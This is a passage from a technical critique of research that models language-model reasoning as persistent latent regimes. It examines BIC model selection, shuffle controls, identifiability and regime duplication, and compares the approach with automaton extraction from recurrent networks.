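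| Llama-8B | 4.80, 4.40 | 3.00, 5.20 | 5.40, 4.40 | 5.20, 4.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.40, 4.80 | 2.00, 5.20 | 3.00, 4.20 | 2.00, 7.00 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.60, 6.60 | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.40, 7.40 | 3.00, 6.20 |
| 32B pair | 5.62, 6.00 | 3.50, 4.25 | 5.62, 5.75 | 6.25, 6.38 |

The reasoning model has more regimes in 12 of the 16 comparisons. On Llama-8B, however, it has fewer on three of the four benchmarks, and the averages are equal only because of MATH-500. When the researchers averaged over a middle and a late layer, Llama's base model had more regimes, 4.80 against 4.55. The abstract describes the changes in state use as "model-dependent", which is more accurate than the figure captions.

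The abstract puts more weight on "differentiated transition structure", because the distance from uniform rises in all four pairs. But this measure adds little information beyond the two columns before it. For each row of the matrix, the distance is the total amount by which entries exceed 1/K. If only the probability of staying in the same regime exceeds 1/K, the distance is persistence minus 1/K, and that formula reproduces every value in the column to within 0.02. With five regimes and a persistence of 0.82, the other four probabilities sum to 0.18, so none can exceed 0.2. The distance is then 0.62 whether exits from the regime always lead to the same successor or to one chosen at random.

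The measure therefore rises with K. In Qwen-14B, persistence hardly changes (0.78 and 0.77), and nearly all of the measure's increase from 0.43 to 0.58 comes from having more regimes. If BIC chose too many regimes, the measure is also too high.

### Longer answers and BIC

Models trained for reasoning usually write much longer answers, and each sentence adds an observation. BIC's penalty per observation falls as the number of observations grows, so the same structure can be counted as a separate regime in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

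Suppose the encoder produces three numbers per sentence, and a base model writes 8 sentences for each GSM8K problem while its reasoning version writes 40. By the paper's parameter count, a fourth regime adds 24 parameters. To justify adding it, the fit must improve by 0.0022 nats per sentence on the base model's 59,784 sentences, but by only 0.0005 on the reasoning model's 298,920. If both models had the same slightly curved relationship, and a further linear rule improved the fit by 0.001 nats per sentence in each, only the reasoning model would get the extra regime.

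More data can also help BIC detect real regimes. When Nasri and colleagues simulated counts from three regimes, BIC found all three in 49% of runs with 250 steps and in 96% of runs with 500. A base model with short answers might therefore have regimes that BIC misses for lack of data. In practice, the more common worry is that BIC selects too many regimes. *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (2024), which likewise counts the observations of all sequences together, found that BIC tended to do this.

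According to the appendix, BIC chose K "per trajectory", which would make answer length matter far more. With the same three-dimensional vectors, a second regime would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 1.5 nats per sentence in a 20-sentence answer, but only about 0.5 in a 100-sentence answer. But another caption describes one K for each combination of seed and layer, and the whole-number averages fit that description better.

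The counts by benchmark only partly support the idea that more text leads to more regimes. MATH-500 has the fewest problems and also the fewest regimes in both 32B models. In the reasoning version of Qwen-14B, it has 3.00 regimes, while the other benchmarks have at least 6.20. But the same model has its highest count, 7.40, on SVAMP, which has only 800 short problems, so the amount of text can't be the only influence.

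A smaller experiment has the same ambiguity. Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1 and refitted the regimes at several checkpoints. In the first quarter of training, the number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. A model that learns from long answers will start to write them, so the jump on MATH-500 could reflect new structure, more sentences or both. Persistence fell during this training, which doesn't fit the paper's title, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. The researchers suggest that persistence may need longer or fuller training to recover.

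One could test the effect of length directly by randomly subsampling the reasoning model's answers until both models have the same number of sentences, then running BIC again. This would take little compute. If Qwen-1.5B still had 5 regimes against 2 or 3, length would not explain the difference.

### Four controls

The researchers ran four controls. At least two of them fixed K at 5, so they test persistence and transitions but not the number of regimes.

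The first comparison used only the GSM8K problems that both models of a pair had solved, which left 1,065 problems for Qwen-1.5B and 1,116 for Qwen-14B. An unbroken run in one regime lasted 2.18 sentences on average in the 1.5B base model and 4.73 in its reasoning version. For Qwen-14B, the averages were 2.86 and 8.65. Correctness therefore doesn't explain the difference in run length. With the same limit of five regimes, the base and reasoning models both used all five.

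Longer answers could still contribute to longer runs. If a base model sets up a problem in two sentences and computes in two more, while its reasoning-tuned version takes eight sentences for each stage, the runs are four times as long although the stages are the same. This can be called persistence, but it's a much weaker claim than saying that the stages are organised in a new way. Measuring each run as a share of its answer's length would distinguish the two cases.

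The second control, the most informative one, shows that sentence order affects run length, and more so in the reasoning models. The researchers shuffled the sentences within each answer and refitted the SLDS to the same short vectors. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average run fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. The gap between reasoning and base models was larger in the true order for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark (this control left out the 32B pair). For both Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, shuffling changed the gap's sign on two or three benchmarks.

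But some persistence remains even when the sentences are shuffled. If five regimes were equally common and followed one another at random, runs would average 1.25 sentences. In the two benchmarks with full results, runs in the shuffled answers averaged between 1.32 and 4.55 sentences. For Llama's base model on MATH-500, shuffling only shortened the average run from 3.91 to 3.71. This is probably because sentences from one answer resemble each other, so a single regime can cover most of an answer in any order. That base model's regimes may reflect the problem more than the stage of the reasoning.

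Because CEBRA pulls neighbouring sentences together, it could create persistence by itself. For the third control, the researchers retrained it on pairs of sentences that came from the same answer but were not neighbours. Persistence was still higher in the reasoning model in all 12 combinations, though for Qwen-14B on MATH-500 the difference was only 0.66 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the difference is not an artefact of pairing neighbours. It could still be an artefact of pairing sentences from the same answer, because the encoder still learns to keep those together.

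The fourth control varied or removed the prior on the transition matrix, and the results barely moved. The number of regimes changed by at most 0.10. The paper describes this as a prior that encourages persistence, but its formula adds the same constant to every transition count:

$$\hat T_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}+\kappa}{\sum_{j}(n_{ij}+\kappa)},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the expected number of moves from regime $i$ to regime $j$. Adding $\kappa$ everywhere pulls each row towards equal probabilities and slightly lowers persistence when it is high. So a prior of this form could not have produced the persistent regimes, and removing it could not have exposed them as an artefact.

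### Other pipelines, other counts

Harrasse and colleagues also tried two other ways of finding regimes in the same activations. Replacing EM with a mixture of experts (a network that learns which of several predictors to apply) gave fewer regimes and the highest persistence. Replacing CEBRA with PCA often gave more regimes, and they were much shorter-lived. In some settings, the PCA version predicted about as well as the main method.

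They preferred CEBRA with EM because it balances predictive fit and structure, and noted that its moderate number of regimes suits the "small-cardinality policy picture" of the main text. The second reason is circular if the small number of regimes is also a conclusion. They report that the PCA version still separates base from reasoning models, and this agreement matters more than any of the counts. Each pipeline gives a different number of regimes for Qwen-14B.

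The paper's theoretical argument doesn't show that CEBRA predicts more accurately than PCA. The paper derives an upper bound on each method's prediction error and concludes that CEBRA has the smaller error exactly when its bound is smaller, but an error can lie anywhere below its bound. Even if that conclusion were correct, CEBRA would have the smaller error in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models but in only 4 of 16 for base models. If PCA suits most base models better, using CEBRA for both kinds of model could by itself make the base models look less structured.

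### Labels that have seen the next step

To show that regimes help with prediction, the researchers compared the SLDS with a single linear rule. In a real forecast, the probability of each regime can depend only on the past. With $z_t$ for the short vector of sentence $t$, the weight of regime $j$ for the next sentence is

$$w_{t+1}(j)=\sum_k P(s_t=k\mid z_1,\dots,z_t)\,T_{kj}.$$

Nasri and colleagues weight their forecasts in this way. Harrasse and colleagues instead define each label as the most probable regime given the whole answer, which includes the sentence to be predicted. The leak that may have raised Carson and Reisizadeh's R² could therefore occur here too.

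The regimes raised R² by only 0.035 to 0.116 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and labels that depend on the outcome could easily produce gains of that size. But such labels should also have raised R² for the shuffled answers, where it fell in every case, by as much as 0.437. The indexing may explain these drops. In the main text, the regime at step $t$ governs the move from $t$ to $t+1$, but in the appendix's E-step it governs the move into $t$. If the software fitted the labels one way and predicted the other way, each label would describe the previous move. It would then help predict the next move only when regimes persist, and would make predictions worse when the order is random. Recomputing the gains with the weights above would remove the doubt.

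Whatever the cause, the gains were larger for the base model in all six pairs. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, the gain was 0.088 for the base model and 0.039 for the reasoning model. One would expect the opposite if reasoning training had given the model a richer set of regimes to switch between.

### The state-swap test

The state-swap test is meant to show that regimes are more than arbitrary labels. After fitting the SLDS, the researchers randomly reassigned its linear rules among the regimes 50 times, without changing the rules themselves. R² dropped substantially for every model and benchmark.

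The test swaps only the rules and leaves the labels in place. If predictions get worse, the rules differ and the labels mark where each one fits. The regime numbers are still arbitrary, because swapping the labels and rules together would not have changed any prediction.

Data without any regimes can pass this test. If we label draws from a single bell curve by the half they fall in, the labels give an R² of 0.64, as in the earlier example of a leak. Swapping the predictions for the two halves, 0.80 and −0.80, lowers R² to −1.91. The drop of 2.55 is large, but the only structure is what we imposed by using the outcome to assign the labels.

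The size of the drop also depends on K. On average, a random reassignment leaves one regime with its own rule, which is half of the regimes when K is 2 and a sixth when K is 6. Larger drops in models with more regimes are therefore partly due to K itself. Testing whether this particular partition matters would require fitting a rival partition with its own rules and comparing the two on held-out answers.

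### A similarity score that starts near the top

Harrasse and colleagues also asked whether a model has the same regimes on different benchmarks. They trained one encoder on GSM8K, applied it unchanged to the other three benchmarks, and fitted a separate SLDS with K = 4 to each. After Hungarian matching, they scored the similarity of two transition matrices as

$$S_T=1-\frac{\lVert T_1-T_2\rVert_F}{\sqrt{2K}},$$

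where the numerator is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro all scored at least 0.85 with one another. The paper takes this to mean that the regimes are intrinsic to the model's reasoning.

A score of 0.85 is unremarkable for persistent regimes, because two matrices can score that high with nothing in common except that their regimes tend to last. For example, if each regime persists with probability 0.8 in one matrix and 0.7 in the other, and otherwise switches to any of the other three with equal probability, the diagonal entries differ by 0.1 and the off-diagonal entries by 0.033. The numerator is then 0.23 and the score is 0.92.

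Real differences in structure hardly lower the score. If regimes follow one another in a fixed cycle in one matrix and in random order in the other, and persistence is 0.8 in both, the score is still 0.88. No two four-regime matrices with a persistence of 0.8 for every regime can score below 0.80. A useful baseline would keep the diagonals of the fitted matrices and shuffle the other entries in each row.

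The second score compares the centres of the regimes and was at least 0.76 for the same three benchmarks. The researchers first rotated one set of centres to fit the other as closely as possible. The benchmarks all used the same encoder, so their centres already had common coordinates, and the rotation could hide real differences. For example, in four or more dimensions, any four mutually perpendicular directions can be rotated exactly onto any other four.

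In the paper's third, stronger check, the linear rules learned from one of these benchmarks predicted the others better than a single linear rule fitted to the target benchmark did. This suggests that some of the dynamics carry over, subject to the doubt about labels assigned using the next step. MATH-500 matched less well, which the paper attributes to its longer and more complex answers.

### Steering and pruning

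Two experiments used the regimes to change or select answers. The first, called policy transplantation, tried to make a base model follow the dynamics of its reasoning version. Every 20 tokens, the software found the reasoning model's regime whose centre was nearest to the base model's current activation. It then looked up the most probable next regime and pushed the activation in the direction favoured by that regime's rule.

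The researchers tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of its GSM8K problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46%. In the other four settings the share was between 22% and 33%.

The paper's unsteered result is zero by construction, because the problems were selected for having failed all eight unsteered attempts. The model would sometimes solve such problems in another eight attempts without steering. If the base model's chances of solving a problem were spread evenly from 0 to 1, we would expect it to solve 8/17, or 47%, of the selected problems in eight fresh attempts. The true distribution probably contains many more problems that the model almost never solves, so the expected share should be lower. Without fresh unsteered attempts, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from steering.

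The push is also less specific than its name suggests. When persistence is around 0.8, the most probable next regime is usually the current one, so the method mostly pushes the base model to stay in its current regime. Except for very short activations, the push has a fixed length however small the predicted difference was, so a natural comparison would be a push of equal length in a random direction. The steering experiments in *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations* included a random-noise control, which made a base model backtrack slightly more often, but the chosen direction had a much larger effect.

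Independent work makes it plausible that this general kind of steering can help. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) activated reasoning mechanisms in base models at selected moments. According to a summary by MATS, a research fellowship programme, this closed up to 91% of the performance gap to reasoning models while steering only 12% of tokens. The result supports the idea that base models already have much of the needed ability, but it doesn't support any particular division into regimes.

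The second experiment, PrefixGuard, has the stronger comparison. It starts four answers, stops them at a quarter of the token budget, and continues the one with the best score. The score combines several quantities from the encoder and the SLDS, including a penalty for time spent in regimes associated with wrong answers. PrefixGuard then generates more answers from scratch and selects a final one by a fixed rule.

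It beat self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several attempts, in 11 of 12 settings and by 4.5 percentage points on average. If each setting were an independent coin toss, 11 or more wins out of 12 would happen about once in 315 times. The largest gain, 12.5 points for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, is the least reliable. Self-consistency scored 87.5% there with a standard deviation of 21.7, as it would if three runs scored 100% and one scored 50%.

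The regimes may well carry useful information about which answers will fail. Renaming them would change nothing, since each regime would keep its record of right and wrong answers under the new name. A different partition might work just as well if it also separated promising beginnings from poor ones. Comparing PrefixGuard with versions that use another seed's regimes, or a simple classifier trained on the same short vectors, would show how much of the gain depends on these particular regimes.

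## Splitting and merging regimes

Adding a regime to a switching model can lower its persistence by a quarter without changing the distribution of the data. Harrasse and colleagues prove this in an appendix. They also prove that the regimes of an SLDS are unique apart from their numbering. The two results are compatible because the uniqueness theorem assumes that the analyst knows the number of regimes, K.

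### What the uniqueness theorems assume

A switching model is identifiable up to permutation if any two sets of parameters that give the data the same distribution differ only in how they number the regimes. Harrasse and colleagues prove this for the SLDS under these assumptions:

- Every regime can follow every other regime. (A left-to-right model like Guan's fails this condition.)
- K is known, and no two regimes have the same linear rule and the same noise.
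- The noise has some variance in every direction, and the parameters lie within fixed bounds.

If a wrong guess about the starting regime also matters less as the sequence goes on, the maximum-likelihood fit provably converges to the true parameters. The uniqueness proof has three steps.

1. Fix the current activation at some value $x$. The next activation then comes from a mixture of K normal distributions with means $A_kx+b_k$. Sidney Yakowitz and John Spragins proved in 1968 that a finite mixture of distinct normal distributions can be broken up in only one way, so the data determine these K distributions.
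2. Repeat this for every $x$ and join the pieces into K linear rules. Two linear rules that agree over a whole region agree everywhere, so the pieces fit together in only one way.
3. With the rules known, the joint distribution of three consecutive activations determines the transition matrix.

The second step fails if the rules can be nonlinear. Suppose the activation is a single number $x$, and at each time step a coin toss decides whether the next value is $0.8x$ or $-0.8x$, plus noise. In a second model, the coin toss decides between $0.8|x|$ and $-0.8|x|$, plus the same noise. For any $x$ the two options are the same pair of numbers, so the models assign every sequence the same probability. But the first model's regimes are "keep the sign" and "flip the sign", while the second's are "make it positive" and "make it negative". "Keep the sign" corresponds to "make it positive" when $x$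 is positive and to "make it negative" when $x$ is negative, so the two partitions agree on only about half the time steps, however we match their labels.

An SLDS can't contain the second model, because $|x|$ isn't linear. In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) require nonlinear rules to be analytic, which means that any small piece of a rule determines the rest. Neural networks with smooth activation functions satisfy this condition. Networks built from the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, may not, because they can exactly compute $|x|$, which isn't analytic.

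Balsells-Rodas and colleagues prove, without assuming that the number of regimes K is known, that if two models give the data the same distribution, and the regimes within each model are all distinct, then both models have the same K. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* contains a similar proof, and the definition of identifiability in *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) also doesn't assume that the two models have the same K. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues point out that this gives researchers a basis for choosing K by model selection, which a theorem that assumes K is known can't provide.

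All of these theorems assume that no two regimes are identical, but EM doesn't enforce this. An analyst who fits five regimes when the data have four may get two that are nearly the same.

### How to duplicate a regime

Harrasse and colleagues start from a true model with $K^*$ regimes and build a larger one with the same distribution.

1. Choose a regime $r$ and replace it with $m$ copies, each with the same matrix, offset and noise as $r$. The new model has $K=K^*+m-1$ regimes.
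2. Give each copy $\ell$ a share $\alpha_\ell$, with the shares adding up to 1. If another regime used to move to $r$ with some probability, it now moves to copy $\ell$ with $\alpha_\ell$ times that probability.
3. Let every copy move to the other regimes with the same probabilities as $r$ did.
4. Divide the probability $\Pi_{rr}$ that $r$ stayed where it was among the copies. Copy $\ell$ moves to copy $\ell'$ with probability $\Pi_{rr}Q_{\ell\ell'}$, where each row of $Q$ adds up to 1 and moving by $Q$ leaves the shares $\alpha$ unchanged.

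The total probabilities of entering, staying in and leaving the group of copies are the same as they were for $r$. All the copies also move the activation in the same way, so treating them as one regime gives the original model, and every sequence of activations is exactly as probable as before.

Persistence does change, because a move from one copy to another counts as a switch. If $\pi_r$ is the share of time spent in $r$, persistence falls by

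$$\pi_r\,\Pi_{rr}\,(1-\bar\delta),\qquad \bar\delta=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell Q_{\ell\ell},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average probability that a copy is followed by itself when the model stays in the group.

For example, take two equally common regimes that each stay where they are with probability 0.9. Persistence is 0.9. Now split the second regime into two equal copies that alternate at random, so that every entry of $Q$ is one half. The transition matrix becomes

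$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.05&0.05\\0.10&0.45&0.45\\0.10&0.45&0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first regime still takes up half the time, and each copy takes up a quarter. Persistence is now $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.45=0.675$. Other choices of $Q$ give other values, and they also change the remaining statistics that Harrasse and colleagues use to compare language models:

| Model | Persistence | Effective number of states | Distance from uniform | Spectral gap |
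|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regimes | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Copies never exchange directly | 0.90 | 2.83 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Copies exchange at random | 0.675 | 2.83 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Copies always alternate | 0.45 | 2.83 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

All four models give any data set the same likelihood. From the first row to the second, the number of regimes increases, persistence stays nearly the same, the distance from uniform grows and the spectral gap shrinks, much as they did after reasoning training in Qwen-1.5B. These four statistics can't rule out that the extra regimes in Qwen-1.5B are copies, though they don't show that they are.

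### Exact copies and near copies

The fall from 0.9 to 0.675 is in the transition matrix, and the labels may not show it. Since the data contain no information about which copy is active, the probability of each copy at any step is just its share of the probability of $r$. A program that picks the most probable regime therefore always picks the copy with the largest share, or the first one on the list if the shares are equal. It never uses the other copy, and the persistence of the labels stays close to 0.9. (It may also assign fewer steps to the group as a whole. If the first regime has a probability of 0.4 at some step and the two copies have 0.3 each, the first regime wins although the group is more probable.)

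This matters because Harrasse and colleagues define persistence in two ways. Their main results use the share of steps at which the label stays the same, while one of their controls uses the average diagonal entry of the transition matrix. Both measures are 0.9 for the two-regime model. For the model with randomly exchanging copies, the average diagonal entry is 0.6, but the share computed from the labels is still about 0.9.

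In practice, EM fits the model to limited data, so the copies differ slightly. Small variations in the activations then determine which copy is more probable, and the labels switch back and forth between the two, which lowers persistence in the labels too.

Harrasse and colleagues use the construction to explain what they call a cliff, a sharp fall in persistence when K exceeds the true number of regimes. The theorem proves that low-persistence solutions exist beyond that point, but not that EM will converge to one. Solutions that rarely switch between copies have nearly the original persistence. Harrasse and colleagues also argue that persistence is identified for every K up to the true number, but their uniqueness theorem covers only the true K. With fewer regimes, the model is wrong, and splitting an elongated cluster down the middle could lower persistence at any K. A sudden fall is a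 good reason to look for near copies, but it doesn't establish the true number of regimes.

The choice of K may have affected their comparison of persistence. On GSM8K, BIC selected on average three fewer regimes for Qwen-14B's base model than for its reasoning version, and the base model was more persistent (0.81 against 0.75). In the control that gave both models five regimes, the reasoning version was more persistent (0.90 against 0.71). Too many regimes for one model and too few for the other would produce this reversal, but the control also used fewer problems and the other definition of persistence.

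### What BIC can rule out

Harrasse and colleagues write that "no likelihood-based criterion can distinguish" the duplicated model from the true one. This is correct for the likelihood itself, and for BIC when the models have the same K. The three duplicated models in the table have the same BIC, so we can't use it to decide whether persistence is 0.45 or 0.9.

The remark is wrong about BIC when the models differ in K. BIC penalizes the third regime's parameters, and an exact copy of a regime doesn't improve the fit, so the two-regime model has a clearly better BIC. The paper's main results use a K chosen by BIC, which gives them some protection against duplicate regimes, though results with K fixed in advance have less.

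But the usual justification for BIC does not hold when a model contains duplicate regimes. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. In a regular model, the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic near its maximum, and the likelihood peak narrows in each direction in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. With $p$ parameters, the volume under the peak, relative to its height, therefore shrinks like $n^{-p/2}$. Taking $-2$ times the logarithm of this factor gives BIC's penalty of $p\ln n$.

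When a regime is duplicated, the likelihood has a ridge instead of a peak, because changing the shares $\alpha$ or the exchange matrix $Q$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. More data doesn't narrow the ridge in those directions. Statisticians call such a model singular because its Fisher information matrix, which measures the curvature of the log-likelihood, can't be inverted. An estimate based on the number of parameters therefore overstates how fast the marginal likelihood falls.

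Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, show the size of the error in a simple case. Their model is a mixture of two normal distributions with known variance, so it has three parameters (one weight and two means). They simulated data sets of 50 to 100 observations, subtracted the log-likelihood under the true distribution from the log marginal likelihood, and estimated the slope of twice this difference against $\ln n$. When the data came from two components, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that BIC assumes. When the data came from a single normal distribution, the slope was −1.62, compared with −1.5 in large-sample theory.

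A single normal distribution with an unknown mean has one parameter and a slope of −1. The penalty for the unneeded second component is therefore only $0.5\ln n$ under the marginal likelihood, compared with $2\ln n$ under BIC.

In Sumio Watanabe's general theory, a number $\lambda$ called the learning coefficient replaces $p/2$, so the penalty becomes $2\lambda\ln n$ plus smaller terms. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) describes $\lambda$ as determining the effective number of parameters. But $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution, including the true number of components, which the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer address this with a criterion called sBIC, which averages over the possible numbers of components and equals BIC when the model is regular.

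Using sBIC for an SLDS would require its learning coefficients, or at least good bounds on them, which are hard to get. In 2013, Drton and Plummer noted that nobody had explicitly treated even normal mixtures with unknown variance, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) is still about two-dimensional cases.

BIC's excessive penalty does no harm when rejecting duplicate regimes, but differences between BIC values are less trustworthy. Analysts often read a difference of 10 as odds of about 150 to 1, a conversion that assumes a regular model. With language-model activations, the problem of wrongly shaped regimes, described earlier, probably matters more.

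### Checking for splits

An overlap table is the first check for a split. In this invented example, fits with K = 3 and K = 4 label the same 1,000 steps.

| | New regime 1 | New regime 2 | New regime 3 | New regime 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old regime A** | 390 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Old regime B** | 6 | 288 | 4 | 2 |
| **Old regime C** | 4 | 7 | 150 | 139 |

Hungarian matching pairs C with new regime 3, and under this matching the fits agree on 82.8% of the steps. If we instead assign each new regime to the old one it overlaps most, they agree on 96.7%. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the split of C, which would not change any finding about A or B.

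The overlap table can't show whether the split of C is real. To find out, compare how the two halves behave. The Bhattacharyya distance measures how well one observation can tell two distributions apart. For regimes $i$ and $j$ at the current activation $x$, with predicted means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ and average covariance $\bar\Sigma=(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)/2$, it is

$$B_{ij}(x)=\tfrac18(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i||\Sigma_j|}}.$$

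The distance is zero only if the two predictions are identical. If they have equal variance and their means are one standard deviation apart, the distance is 0.125, and the best rule for telling two equally common regimes apart is wrong 31% of the time. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the distance is 2 and the error rate is 2.3%.

Harrasse and colleagues use this distance to compare encoders and to bound the share of wrong labels by $(K-1)e^{-B}$. The bound is loose. Random guessing among $K$ equally common regimes is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$, so the bound is informative only if $B$ exceeds $\ln K$, or about 1.6 for five regimes. A more direct use of the distance would be to report it for the closest pair of regimes at each $K$, since a value near zero indicates a duplicate.

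Analysts should average the distance between two regimes' predictions over activations that occur in those regimes, because comparing the matrices entry by entry can mislead. For example, the rules $0.9x$ and $0.5x+4$ have very different slopes, but both predict 9 when $x$ is 10. If all the activations in both regimes are close to 10, the regimes are practically copies of each other.

A split is meaningful for the order of reasoning only if the halves also differ in which regimes tend to follow them. Two exact copies of a regime have the same probabilities of switching to each of the other regimes. If new regimes 3 and 4 have similar rules but one usually leads to A and the other to B, merging them would lose real information about the sequence.

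### Merging, refitting and reporting

The most direct test is to merge the suspected pair and refit. Merging two regimes means adding the probabilities of entering them and averaging the probabilities of leaving them, weighted by occupancy. For the two copies in the example, this gives back a self-transition probability of 0.9. EM can then start from the merged model. If the held-out likelihood hardly falls, the split added little, and the researcher should report persistence for the merged model as well. A conclusion that holds only before the merger then depends on a distinction that the data barely support.

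Sometimes a fit has one regime too many in one part of the data and one too few in another. This happened in the earlier example of four tight groups, where k-means got stuck with two centres in one group. Neither centre could move in small steps to the part with too few, because every small move made the fit worse.

Split-and-merge EM makes the large move directly by merging two similar regimes and splitting a third that fits poorly. It then runs EM again and keeps the result if the likelihood has risen. With five regimes, there are 10 pairs to merge and, for each pair, three remaining regimes to split, so each round has at most 30 moves to try. The method works well for escaping bad local optima. It keeps K fixed, so it can't choose the number of regimes, and it can't decide between solutions with nearly equal likelihoods.

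When seeds disagree about the details, researchers can report the coarser partition on which they agree. To find it, they use the overlap table of two fits to link any two regimes that share steps. Regimes connected by a chain of links form one group, and both fits agree on which steps belong to each group. In the twelve-step example, comparing seed A with the K = 4 run gives seed A's three regimes. Seeds A and C have no boundary in common, so the links connect all their regimes, and the only partition they share puts all twelve steps in one group.

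In real data, a few stray steps would link nearly all the regimes, so the analyst has to ignore small overlaps, such as those below 5% of both regimes, and should report the threshold. With a 5% threshold, the 1,000-step table gives three groups.

### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

Researchers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when they tried to extract finite-state machines from recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its activation at each step. A deterministic finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it moves between a finite number of states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string.

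Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks to classify strings of 0s and 1s according to a hidden set of rules. They divided each neuron's activation range into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ cells for $N$ neurons. They treated each cell that the network visited as a state and recorded which cell each symbol led to. They then used a standard algorithm to reduce the resulting automaton to the smallest equivalent one.

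In one test, the hidden rules came from a random ten-state automaton. Before the reduction, every extracted automaton seemed different. After it, the same ten-state automaton appeared for $q=2$ in a network with ten neurons and for $q=2$, 3 and 4 in a network with six. The other values of $q$ gave automata that were all different and usually very large. Giles and colleagues chose the small recurring automaton, which matched the original exactly. The trained networks themselves made errors on strings of up to 15 symbols, usually on under 1% of them.

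Agreement across networks, seeds and values of $q$ is good evidence, and checking for it resembles the best practice for regimes. But the reduction step doesn't guarantee this agreement. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that different values of $q$ could give different minimal automata for one network, and several of these could classify every training string correctly. They preferred the smallest $q$ that explained the training data. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) warns that the number of clusters can have a similarly large effect when k-means divides the space.

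### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that finite state machines extracted from recurrent networks can be illusions created by how the observer divides the activation space. He wrote that two states of a computation are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead groups activations that are close together now.

He demonstrated the difference with a network of three units whose output is A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At first all the points gave the same output, but after 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the network's whole range. Making the cells smaller only delays this spread. An automaton built from the cells appears to have random transitions, even though the network is deterministic.

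In Kolen's other example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and regularly notes whether it is on the left or the right. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The sequences from wheels of many speeds together form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognise because it would have to count without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, there are three run lengths to compare, and the language becomes context-sensitive, which is a more complex class. The wheels are the same in both cases, so the difference in apparent complexity comes from the observer's choice of two regions or three.

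Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its activation space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton for that computation. So there is a definite state structure to find if the network performs such a computation. Kolen's chaotic network and spinning wheels do not meet that condition.

### Why merging by behaviour has one answer

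Regular languages are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. Each has a smallest deterministic automaton, which is unique except for the names of its states. It is unique because, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, it has exactly one state for each class of equivalent string beginnings. Two beginnings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives two strings in the language or two strings outside it.

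The minimal automaton that accepts strings without three 0s in a row has four states. Three of them record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one or two, which is all that matters if it doesn't yet contain three in a row. The fourth is for strings that already contain three in a row and so can never be accepted, whatever follows. A larger automaton might also track whether the number of symbols so far is odd or even. Merging equivalent states removes that distinction, because it never affects whether a string is accepted.

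This procedure has one result because equivalence is exact and transitive. If $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is equivalent to $c$, so the order of merging doesn't matter and the language determines the number of states. Closeness isn't transitive. For example, if three activations lie at 0, 4 and 8 and we group any that are at most 5 apart, 4 belongs with both 0 and 8, but 0 and 8 don't belong together. Clustering has to put a boundary somewhere, and its location depends on the distance measure, K and often the seed.

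The theorem also applies only to deterministic machines. If an automaton can have several next states for the same current state and input, two smallest versions of it can differ in more than the names of their states.

The identifiability theorems for switching models imply that if we knew the exact distribution of the data and it came from a model of the assumed kind, removing duplicates would leave one set of regimes, up to renaming. With a finite sample, we can only estimate whether two regimes are equal, so we still have to choose how similar they must be before we merge them.

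Defining states by behaviour doesn't guarantee stable results in practice either. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 recurrent networks from ten seeds and compared clustering followed by minimisation with L*, an algorithm that builds an automaton by having the network classify chosen strings. On simple regular languages, the two methods did about equally well when the network had learned the language perfectly. When training stopped early, at no more than 90% accuracy, L* sometimes returned over 100 states, including for a language that needs only three.

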